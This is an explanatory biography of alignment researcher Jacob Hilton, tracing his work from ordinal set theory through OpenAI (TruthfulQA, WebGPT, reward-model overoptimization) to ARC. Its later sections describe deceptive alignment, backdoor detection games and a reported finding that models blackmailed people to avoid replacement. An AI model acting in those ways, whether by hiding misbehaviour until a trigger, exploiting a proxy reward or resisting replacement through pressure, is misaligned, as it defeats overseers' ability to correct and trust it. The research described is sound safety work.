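# Jacob Hilton: from set theory to OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center

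## From set theory to reinforcement learning, up to 2021

Jacob Hilton is a British-trained mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. He received a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds in 2016 and worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from about 2018 to early 2023. He then joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights. He led ARC for a time and had returned to full-time research there by September 2026.

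### Ordinals and colourings

Hilton's doctoral thesis, *Combinatorics of countable ordinal topologies* (2016), is about ordinals and has nothing to do with AI. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry, *Jacob Haim Hilton*, lists John Kenneth Truss as his adviser. Ordinals, which Georg Cantor introduced in 1883, extend counting into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω·2, then ω·3, and after all of those ω². Set theorists treat each ordinal as the set of all smaller ones. So ω² is a set of points containing every whole number, ω, ω+1, ω·2 and so on, and ω²+1 is the same set with one more point, ω² itself, at the end.

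The ordering also gives a notion of closeness. The points 0, 1, 2, … increase towards ω, so ω is their limit. Similarly, ω·2 is the limit of ω+1, ω+2, …, and ω² is the limit of ω, ω·2, ω·3, …. A point such as 5 or ω+3 has an immediate predecessor, so it is not a limit of other points.

The ordinary pigeonhole principle is that if enough items go into few enough boxes, some box will contain many of them. Eric Milner and Richard Rado extended this to ordinals in 1965, considering only the order of the points in each box. In *The Topological Pigeonhole Principle for Ordinals*, Hilton (2014) solved the harder version in which limits must also be preserved.

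The smallest interesting case has two colours in place of boxes, and the aim is to find a sequence and its limit all in one colour. The least ordinal that guarantees this is ω²+1. To see that ω²+1 is enough, suppose each of its points is coloured red or blue, and the top point, ω², is red. If infinitely many of ω, ω·2, ω·3, … are also red, they form a red sequence with limit ω². Otherwise, all but finitely many of them are blue. If one of these blue points, say ω·7, has infinitely many blue points in the run just below it, those points form a blue sequence with a blue limit. If none of them does, the run below each one contains red points, and picking one from each run gives a red sequence with limit ω².

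The guarantee fails without the top point. One colouring of ω² makes the limit points ω, ω·2, ω·3, … red and everything else blue. The red points increase towards ω², which is no longer in the set, and a blue sequence can only converge to a red point.

Hilton's general formula agrees with this. If the targets are ω^a+1 and ω^b+1, with a and b finite, the answer is ω^(a+b)+1. A sequence with its limit is the case where the exponent is 1. For infinite exponents, a variant called the natural sum replaces ordinary addition. A companion formula covers targets without a top point, and the exponent in its answer is itself a pigeonhole number. Forcing a copy of ω² in one of two colours takes ω³, whereas ω² would be enough if only the order mattered. The exponent is 3 because putting three items in two boxes forces two into the same box.

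The standard axioms of set theory do not determine the answer in one class of cases, where no target exceeds ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal, and at least two targets equal it. Under one well-known extra axiom, no ordinal is large enough. But if the existence of a supercompact cardinal, a very large infinity, is consistent with the standard axioms, then it is also consistent with them that the answer is as small as possible.

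Andrés Caicedo, another set theorist, was independently working on related questions. When he and Hilton found out about each other, they merged their notes into *Topological Ramsey numbers and countable ordinals* (Caicedo and Hilton, 2015), which the American Mathematical Society published in a 2017 volume. In his thesis, Hilton credits the joint chapter to both of them equally. They had apparently not met by then, since he writes in the acknowledgements that he hopes they will some day.

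Their paper is about colouring pairs of points instead of single points. The problem is to find how large an ordinal must be so that every red-blue colouring of its pairs contains either a copy of a given target ordinal with all its pairs red, or k points with all their pairs blue. When the target is a sequence with its limit and k = 3, the answer is again ω²+1. The ordinal ω² is too small because the bad colouring of its points described above can be turned into a bad colouring of its pairs, by painting a pair red if its two points share a colour and blue if they differ. Three points with all pairs blue would need three different colours, and there are only two. A sequence with its limit whose pairs were all red would have points of a single colour, which the original colouring rules out. The main theorem is that for any countable target and any finite k, some countable ordinal is large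 enough. This is a topological version of a 1972 result by Paul Erdős and Milner.

Caicedo and Hilton closed with a list of open questions, one of which has drawn work since. It is whether any countable ordinal larger than ω shares a property of ω: however its pairs are coloured red and blue, it contains either an all-red copy of itself or three points whose pairs are all blue. The copy must preserve limits as well as order. The obvious candidate, ω², has the property if the copy need only preserve order, but falls far short if it must also preserve limits, since Omer Mermelstein later computed that guaranteeing such a copy of ω² requires ω⁶.

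Caicedo and Hilton had noted that any larger example must be a power of ω. In April 2026 Duman, Gönül and colleagues proved in *On Closed Ramsey Numbers of Small Countable Ordinals* that the exponent must itself have the older, order-only version of the property. Combined with earlier results, this leaves only ω^ω, ω^(ω²) and one family of much larger ordinals as possible examples. Duman and colleagues left open whether any of these has the property, and no answer seems to have followed by early December 2026.

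### The route into OpenAI

Jacob_Hilton's earliest post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research is discussed, dates from 29 April 2017. This short post links to a mathematical note, *Stationary algorithmic probability*, which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI alignment. The workshop was about logical uncertainty, meaning how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

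The note follows up Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2006). A standard measure of the complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, but that length depends on which computer runs the program. Müller hoped to remove this dependence using the idea that unusual computers should be hard to emulate. He considered a random walk among universal computers, which moves whenever a random input makes the current machine simulate a different one. If the share of time spent at each machine settled in the long run, those shares would give a natural weighting of computers, without anyone having to choose a preferred one.

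Müller had shown that the walk does not settle. At the workshop, one participant objected that Müller's rules penalised machines that are hard to simulate but not machines that are bad at simulating others, and that the more direct of his two arguments no longer applied if the rules were changed. According to the discussion under the post, "Jacob and Janos" closed this gap. They proved that, for a broad class of hopping rules, the walk cannot settle and the walker may never return to where it started.

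A commenter gave a shorter proof of the weaker half. Each machine has infinitely many twins that differ only in how they relabel their output. If the rules treat twins alike, each twin gets the same share of the walker's time, and infinitely many equal shares cannot add up to one. The commenter thought this was a sign that the symmetry assumption was too strong. That seems right, because there is no obvious reason why the world should be equally simple to describe using an absurdly complicated computer.

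Hilton arrived at OpenAI about a year later. In May 2018, Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman invited applications for a paid six-month apprenticeship for people with no formal background in AI (*OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018*). Fellows spent two months on a curriculum and four on a research project with a mentor. Karl Cobbe, who became Hilton's closest collaborator on reinforcement learning, was in the first cohort, but OpenAI's list of its members does not include Hilton. He could plausibly have joined through the second cohort, though this is not documented. OpenAI (2019) mentioned mathematics among the fields that cohort's members came from and reported hiring all six.

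### Learning by reward

According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, Hilton worked on scaling laws, interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. The work on human feedback was part of his later research on language models. His papers on scaling laws and interpretability were based at least partly on work with video games.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measured error. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward, without being shown correct answers. The part that chooses actions is called the policy. Most methods also train a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current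 situation, and use it to evaluate the policy. If an action leads to more reward than estimated, training makes that action more likely.

The games came from a benchmark called Procgen, which Cobbe, Christopher Hesse, Hilton and John Schulman released in December 2019. It has sixteen simple video games, and a program generates new levels for each so that a system cannot do well by memorising them. The team found that agents trained on too few levels did memorise them, scoring well on those levels and badly on new ones. In some games, it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

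*Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), by Cobbe, Hilton, Oleg Klimov and Schulman, deals with a design choice that arises in every such system, which is whether the policy and value function should share a network. Both need to recognise the same things on the screen, such as enemies and ledges, which favours one network with two outputs. But the two training goals then interfere with each other, because they adjust the same weights. The value function also benefits from many passes over the same data, while the policy does best with few. Two separate networks would solve these problems, but the policy could no longer use the features the value function has learned.

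The method keeps two networks and alternates between two phases.

1. In the policy phase the system plays and improves its policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017, which limits how far the policy can usefully move in one update. The separate value network trains alongside. This goes on for a number of rounds, 32 by default.
2. In the auxiliary phase the system goes back over all the data from those rounds. The policy network has a spare output for predicting value, and training now improves that prediction, so useful visual features flow into the network. A penalty on any change in the action probabilities holds behaviour roughly where it was. The value network gets extra practice too.

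The auxiliary phase minimises the value error plus a constant times the divergence between the old policy and the new one. On almost every Procgen game, the system learned more than PPO did from the same amount of play. In side experiments, training the policy with one pass over the data was close to the best setting, and running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance. A version with a single network, which blocks the value function's influence on the shared layers during the policy phase, did nearly as well as two networks. This suggests that the timing of that influence matters more than the second network. The experiments measured speed of learning on one family of games, against a baseline from the same laboratory.

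The method had one prominent later use. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used it to fine-tune a model that played Minecraft and had first learned from online videos. The model went on to craft diamond tools. The method never replaced plain PPO, which OpenAI went on to use for language models.

A smaller idea from the same group has held up better. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021), by Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, starts from a practical problem with PPO. In ordinary training, a change in the amount of data per update (the batch size) can be offset by changing the size of the steps. This fails with PPO because the policy that collected the data is used both to correct for the data being slightly out of date and as an anchor that the new policy must stay near. Changing the batch size changes how fast that anchor moves.

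To fix this, they used a separate policy for each of the two jobs, with a running average of recent weights as the anchor. Batch size could then change with little effect on learning, and old data did less damage. This tolerance of old data proved useful for language models when Wei Fu, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues adopted the split objective in *AReaL* (2025), a system that trains models to reason while some machines are still generating text with outdated weights.

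### Looking inside a game player

Hilton also used Procgen for research in interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) analyzed a network trained on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin.

They began with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer pushed the value estimate up or down on a given frame. That produces far too many numbers to read, so they grouped parts of the layer that tend to be active together into a handful of features. Many of these features detected particular objects in the game, such as a buzzsaw or an enemy. The resulting interface shows, frame by frame, which objects raise the network's value estimate and which lower it. It also revealed frames in which the network reacted to an object that was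 not there.

A feature that looks like a buzzsaw detector might be doing something else, so the team ran a more direct test. They edited the weights to blind the network to one kind of object, then ran it in the game. When the network was blinded to buzzsaws, they killed it much more often, while its other failures changed comparatively little. This is better evidence than the pictures because it predicts what the network will do.

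The article's boldest proposal was the "diversity hypothesis": interpretable features arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. To test it, the team trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 game levels. Networks trained on more levels did better on unseen ones, and human judges found more of their features interpretable. The trend is suggestive, but it comes from one game, depends on human judgement of what counts as interpretable, and cannot establish an "if and only if" claim.

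In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training on varied scenery had not taught them that the reward was for reaching the coin, and finding such features in the network, even a coin detector, would not by itself have revealed this. Interpretability research has since moved mostly to language models and uses other methods to find features.

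The last of the game papers, *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, came out in January 2023, when Hilton had already spent some time on language models. He, Jie Tang and Schulman looked for a pattern like the one researchers had found in text prediction, where error falls smoothly as models grow. Game scores can stay flat for a long time and then jump, so the three researchers replaced each score with the least computing power that any model in the family needed to reach it. By this measure, performance followed a power law in both model size and amount of play, across several Procgen games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a toy task with handwritten digits.

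The toy task let them vary the horizon, which is roughly how far ahead an action's consequences reach. A longer horizon mostly multiplied the computing power needed by a constant, and the best model size still grew with computing power at about the same rate. Hilton named a post of 1 February 2023 after this result because it bore on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, in which the assumed horizon can change the computing power needed for training by orders of magnitude. A toy task of labelling digits is weak evidence for such a far-reaching forecast, but there was little other experimental evidence.

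## Language models, truthfulness and leaving OpenAI, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Hilton moved from video games to language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and can therefore write it. Cobbe, Hesse and Schulman, his co-authors on Procgen, made the same move. Hilton co-authored *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the GSM8K set of school maths problems and a model that picks the best of many attempted solutions. He also co-authored *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

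InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Much of Hilton's own work in this period was about whether such training produces true answers or just answers that people like.

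### TruthfulQA

His collaboration with Owain Evans, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began with the simpler problem that language models repeat common mistakes. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. If someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, a weak model answers that the mirror is broken, but a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck.

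Stephanie Lin, Hilton and Evans built a test from such cases, *TruthfulQA* (2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. They first wrote questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief, and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They threw out most of the questions it reliably got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, without trying these on the model first.

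An answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims, so a model could get a perfect score by always declining to comment. The researchers therefore also scored whether answers were informative. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging careful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human. It gave informative but false answers 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the human.

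Surprisingly, larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, was truthful 17 percentage points less often than a related model with 125 million. Lin, Hilton and Evans attributed this to what they called imitative falsehoods. Models are trained to predict what people write, and people often write that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Larger models predict text better, so they are more likely to repeat such claims.

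The team also tested whether the larger models did worse because they misread oddly worded questions. Rephrasing the questions gave similar results. When the team made small edits that turned the questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better, as usual. So the problem seems to come from what the models were imitating, and the remedy would be a different training objective. The results in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) fit this. GPT-4 was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than its predecessor before training on human feedback, and much better afterwards.

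TruthfulQA became a standard benchmark, and many developers used its multiple-choice version, which is easier to score. In January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a few simple rules could pick the right option 79.6% of the time without using the question. Evans, Lin and James Chua released a new version with two options per question the same month. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a high score could partly reflect memorisation.

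TruthfulQA tests only whether a model is truthful. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research to which Hilton contributed, Evans distinguishes truthful systems, which avoid saying false things, from honest ones, which accurately report what they believe. Lin, Hilton and Evans came closer to studying honesty in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), where they trained GPT-3 to state its confidence alongside its answers to arithmetic problems. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, even on problems somewhat different from its training problems. Hilton and Evans published together again in 2025.

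### WebGPT

Readers can't easily check an answer that a language model writes from memory. In *WebGPT* (2021), Reiichiro Nakano, Hilton, Suchir Balaji and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll, and save passages as quotations. It then wrote an answer about a paragraph long, citing the passages it had saved. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

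The citations were mainly meant to help the people judging the answers. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still check whether a quoted passage supports a claim, which makes their judgement much more useful as training data.

The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions. The team then trained a reward model on about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers. They used it for reinforcement learning and, separately, for a method called best-of-n, which generates many answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers to the plain imitation model's answer 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little.

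Judges preferred the best system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed the citations to make it fairer. On TruthfulQA, the system's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. These scores were well above GPT-3's but well below people's.

A source can support a false claim, which is a weakness of this approach. WebGPT sometimes quoted unreliable pages, and Nakano and colleagues warned that a more capable model could pick whichever sources the judges would find convincing.

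Chatbots now commonly use a search engine and cite sources when they answer questions, and OpenAI's deep research tool, released in February 2025, builds directly on this approach. The citations have remained a problem. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news, and the journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. The study tested consumer products from 2025, and models have improved a lot since.

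### Truthfulness as practice

Hilton explained the motivation for WebGPT in January 2022, in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Researchers can't yet practise on AGI itself, so Hilton proposed working towards a goal that was achievable within a few years and resembled the problem of aligning AGI in as many ways as possible.

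The goal was a language model as useful as its competitors that rarely states "negligent falsehoods". *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) had developed this idea as a standard for AI systems. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have identified as such. Making one is a failure of alignment, whereas being wrong because nobody knows the answer is a limit on the model's abilities. Hilton suggested that 99.9% of the assistant's unhedged claims should be free of negligent falsehoods, and that 90% of AI researchers should be unable to elicit one in ten messages.

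This problem resembles the harder one partly because the failures are rare and partly because human supervision has limits. Hilton thought that simply training a model on people's judgements would help a lot, but there were already signs with WebGPT that this was starting to fail. Further progress would require people to judge answers with help from AI, for example by having models criticise each other's answers or debate. It would also require adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that make the model fail and the model is then trained on them.

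The main objection in the comments was that the effort would go into the easy part of the problem. Language models might mostly interpolate between examples they have seen. If so, the obvious methods would produce honest answers to more than 90% of ordinary questions, and people would feel pressure to call alignment nearly solved. But almost all of the original problem would lie in the remaining few percent, where a model has to go beyond anything its trainers have shown it.

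Hilton agreed that researchers could neglect robustness or better supervision, or oversell their results, and that the value of the work might well depend on avoiding these mistakes. He added that adversarial training was meant to deal with unfamiliar cases. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that adding hard cases to the training data just extends the range of familiar ones. In the commenter's example, protecting a model against mischievous teenagers does little to prepare it for a world transformed by new technology.

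Hilton's plan does not fully address this, though he presented it as one part of a portfolio and not as a solution. He thought it made the most sense if transformative AI was 10 to 40 years away and arrived gradually.

### When a proxy stops working

The signs of trouble with WebGPT led to Hilton's most influential paper on human feedback. A reward model only imitates human judgement, so a language model optimised strongly enough for its score will eventually produce bad answers that score well. Measuring when this happens is expensive, because people have to judge new answers at every stage.

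Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton got around this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by replacing human judges with a reward model with 6 billion weights. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really getting better.

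At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curve, the team measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Their distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score, counted from its starting value, followed these formulas closely:

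- for best-of-n, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors erode that benefit. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were ¼, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 would raise d to 3, and the improvement would be a quarter smaller than at the peak.

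Proxies that were larger or trained on more data allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. Two other results were less expected. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its score did not start to decline noticeably earlier. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point, so the penalty worked much like stopping early.

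The gold model is also a neural network, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the proxies where real people would not. The exact formulas are therefore less trustworthy than the general shape they describe.

Later researchers have kept using the design. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), used it to study what happens when developers repeatedly collect new judgements and retrain the reward model. Overoptimisation became less severe with each round, but the improvements got smaller. Some developers have avoided the problem where they can. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero reasoning model (2025) with rule-based checks of its answers, reasoning that the model might exploit a neural reward model in large-scale training. Such checks work for mathematics and code but don't help much with questions that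 have no checkable answer.

### Defending OpenAI

Hilton also wrote several shorter posts in 2022, including a call for research on procedures for judging factual accuracy and a deep learning curriculum for people entering alignment. The post that attracted the most attention, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022), was meant to correct what he saw as the alignment community's mistaken impressions of his employer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, reviewed a draft, but Hilton said that the decision to write it and the views were his own.

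He estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He denied that most of its alignment researchers had left for Anthropic, the rival company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. He thought that OpenAI's leaders cared about the risk of human extinction from AI, and that their disagreements with critics were largely about facts. But he wanted more of the company's effort to go into alignment, and if forced to choose, he would probably have slowed its capabilities work.

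Adam Scholl gave the strongest reply. He argued that hardly anyone held three of the five misconceptions, so refuting them only appeared to answer critics. He said the point about Anthropic was literally true but misleading, because it counted one team and left out the many safety-minded people in other jobs who had left. His larger complaint was that OpenAI had built a productive department for creating the risk and a small one for reducing it. Hilton's own headcount is consistent with that description.

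Other commenters disputed whether the 30 were doing alignment research. One put the true figure at around 10 and singled out WebGPT as harmful because it amounted to reinforcement learning on the internet. Hilton had discussed this worry in January. He thought that restrictions on models' internet access would have to be very strict to make much difference, and that it was better to discover problems while the stakes were low. Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC after leaving OpenAI, wrote that the WebGPT team had asked him about the risks early on and that he had found the case for them weak. He believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if the arguments against it had been better. His account is decent evidence about the team's motives, but it doesn't settle whether the project was a good idea.

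### Leaving, and the exit agreement

Hilton left OpenAI in early 2023, and by 12 June he was helping to recruit researchers for ARC. He has said little in public about why he left. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out*, he left on good terms and did not intend to criticise the company. He had written in 2022 that he found both practical and theoretical work attractive because he was uncertain how difficult alignment would be, so his move to a theoretical group need not imply a falling-out.

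When Hilton left OpenAI, he signed an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. In a post on 24 May 2024, he wrote that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", meaning the stake he had already earned. Hetzner (2024) reproduced the post in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

He could write this because the journalist Kelsey Piper had revealed the agreements in Vox a week earlier, after another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Business Insider's *Silicon Valley doesn't seem to be buying Sam Altman's NDA pleas* (2024) recounts that Vox then published company documents with his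 signature. On 23 May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former employees from these clauses, and Hilton heard from OpenAI the same day.

In his thread, Hilton called for AI companies to protect people who speak out in the public interest. OpenAI could still threaten to keep former staff from selling their shares, which do not trade publicly, because it controls who may take part in its occasional sales. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI fallout*, regarded this threat as the company's remaining hold over them.

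Hilton was more measured than some of OpenAI's critics. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post published in the following days, listed more than 500 people who might have signed non-disparagement agreements, including some who by then held senior policy and safety jobs, and questioned whether the public could trust these people. Hilton replied that it had been "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to use the agreements so widely, but that the post was wrong to treat them as banning anything that might lower the company's value. He disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

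On 4 June 2024 he signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous. They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate through people's equity
2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
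3. to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Hilton also joined the legal fight over OpenAI's structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in his 2022 post he had cited the nonprofit board's authority over the business as a reason not to think of it as a purely commercial company. By 2025 OpenAI was planning to restructure, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing to stop it. In April 2025 Hilton and eleven other former employees asked the court to consider a brief on the question, according to NBC San Diego. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes their argument that removing the nonprofit's control would "fundamentally violate its mission". The court refused the brief because it made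 factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues at hand, according to the order reproduced in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*.

Later that April, as Fortune reported, Hilton signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter against the restructuring. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control and completed a revised restructuring on that basis in October 2025.

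He also became more critical of OpenAI. In May 2024 he still stood by most of the individual points in his 2022 post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, but he was less sure what OpenAI's leaders had believed or cared about, and thought the post's overall message was off. In March 2026 he added a warning to the post, saying that many of its claims were no longer true and that readers should know that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth". ARC also collaborated with OpenAI that year.

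## Joining ARC: explanations, backdoors and rare events, 2023 to mid-2025

When Hilton joined ARC, which Christiano had founded in 2021, it had two groups with little connection to each other. One, under Beth Barnes, tested whether language models could do dangerous things such as operating on their own, and later split off as METR. Hilton joined the other, a tiny theory group. An early description on a forum page, *Alignment Research Center*, lists Christiano, Mark Xu and Hilton as researchers and Kyle Scott as handling operations.

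The Alignment Research Center says it is unsatisfied with any algorithm if someone can tell a plausible story about how the algorithm eventually breaks down. This unusual approach lets the group rule out most ideas without experiments, so it can consider many of them quickly. However, the group may miss methods that would work because of some helpful structure in real networks.

Hilton was worried about AI, but less than some of his colleagues. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, a summary last edited in October 2023, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 1–10%. He thought the case that AI would become very powerful was strong, citing the analogy with the human brain, theoretical reasons to expect neural networks to learn, and evidence that more computing power improves performance. He found the evidence for misalignment much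 more uncertain. He said models often learned the wrong goal, but those failures were easy to explain, and more training data could plausibly fix many of them. He attributed only about half of the existential risk to misalignment, and the rest to other causes, including misuse.

He also saw no empirical evidence at the time that existing models sought power. That observation is now out of date, since in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces to avoid being replaced. Hilton does not seem to have published a newer estimate.

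### Explanations in place of tests

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about rare failures, Hilton (2025) discussed deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training. His example was a model that behaves well until it finds evidence that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because none of them would contain that evidence. But the network must do some computation to recognise the evidence, and a good enough account of its weights might expose that computation.

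Interpretability researchers look for such accounts, usually in words and pictures that people can understand. Formal verification, which proves that a program has some property, needs no human judgement but is probably far too strict for a large network. ARC wanted something in between, a mathematical account that a computer could find and use automatically without proving everything. It calls this a heuristic explanation.

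Mathematicians already reason this way informally. Near one billion, about one whole number in 21 is prime. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, about one number in 430 would begin a pair of "twin" primes. But independence is only a default assumption, which can be revised. Accounting for the fact that the two numbers are either both odd or both even doubles the estimate, and considering divisibility by 3 and by larger primes changes it further. Such arguments aren't proofs, but they persuaded mathematicians that there are infinitely many twin primes.

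ARC wanted to turn this habit into an algorithm. Its *Research update* describes a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. For a neural network, the quantity could be how often it does something catastrophic.

In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Hilton (2024) explained how this might help with alignment. One application is to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to show up in tests. Developers could then choose or train models for which the estimate is very low. The other is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason.

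The usual example of an anomaly comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Xu. A system predicts what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. The cameras could show the diamond because it is still there, or because someone has tampered with them. The pictures are the same in both cases, but the explanation should be different. In an interview, Filan (2023) asked Xu whether the idea could catch bad behaviour without anyone knowing in advance exactly what the behaviour looks like. This is the idea's main attraction, since people may not be able to list the ways a very capable system could deceive them.

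### A game about backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently when it receives a particular input, the trigger. It resembles deceptive alignment, except that a human attacker, rather than an accident of training, causes the hidden behavior. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Xu (2024) used this resemblance to ask when detection is possible at all.

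Earlier work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by examining the model alone. So the ARC team gave the defender an easier job, which is to look at the model together with one input and decide whether that input is the trigger. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1, and the game goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function and a distribution of inputs.
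2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second function, which gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

The order matters because an attacker who saw the trigger before choosing the original function could start with one that already had an odd exception at that input, and "insert" the backdoor by moving the exception elsewhere. The altered function would look just like a normal one.

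With unlimited computing power, the result depends on ε and on how flexible the allowed functions are, as measured by their VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise. If only those d inputs ever occur, every pattern of answers on them comes from an allowed function, so the defender can't tell when an attacker has flipped one answer.

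When ε is small enough, the defender wins by using a learning algorithm. The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, so the chance of including one whose output the attacker changed is at most one in five. The algorithm uses the results to predict the function's output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's output.

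The team proved that the error rate is at most about 15dε, given enough repetitions. If d is 100 and the attacker can change one input in a million, the defender is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time. If the attacker can change one in a thousand, the bound guarantees nothing.

That strategy can take exponential time, so the team also considered defenders who must work quickly. Any class of functions that can be learned quickly can also be defended quickly. Some classes can be defended quickly but not learned quickly, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits.

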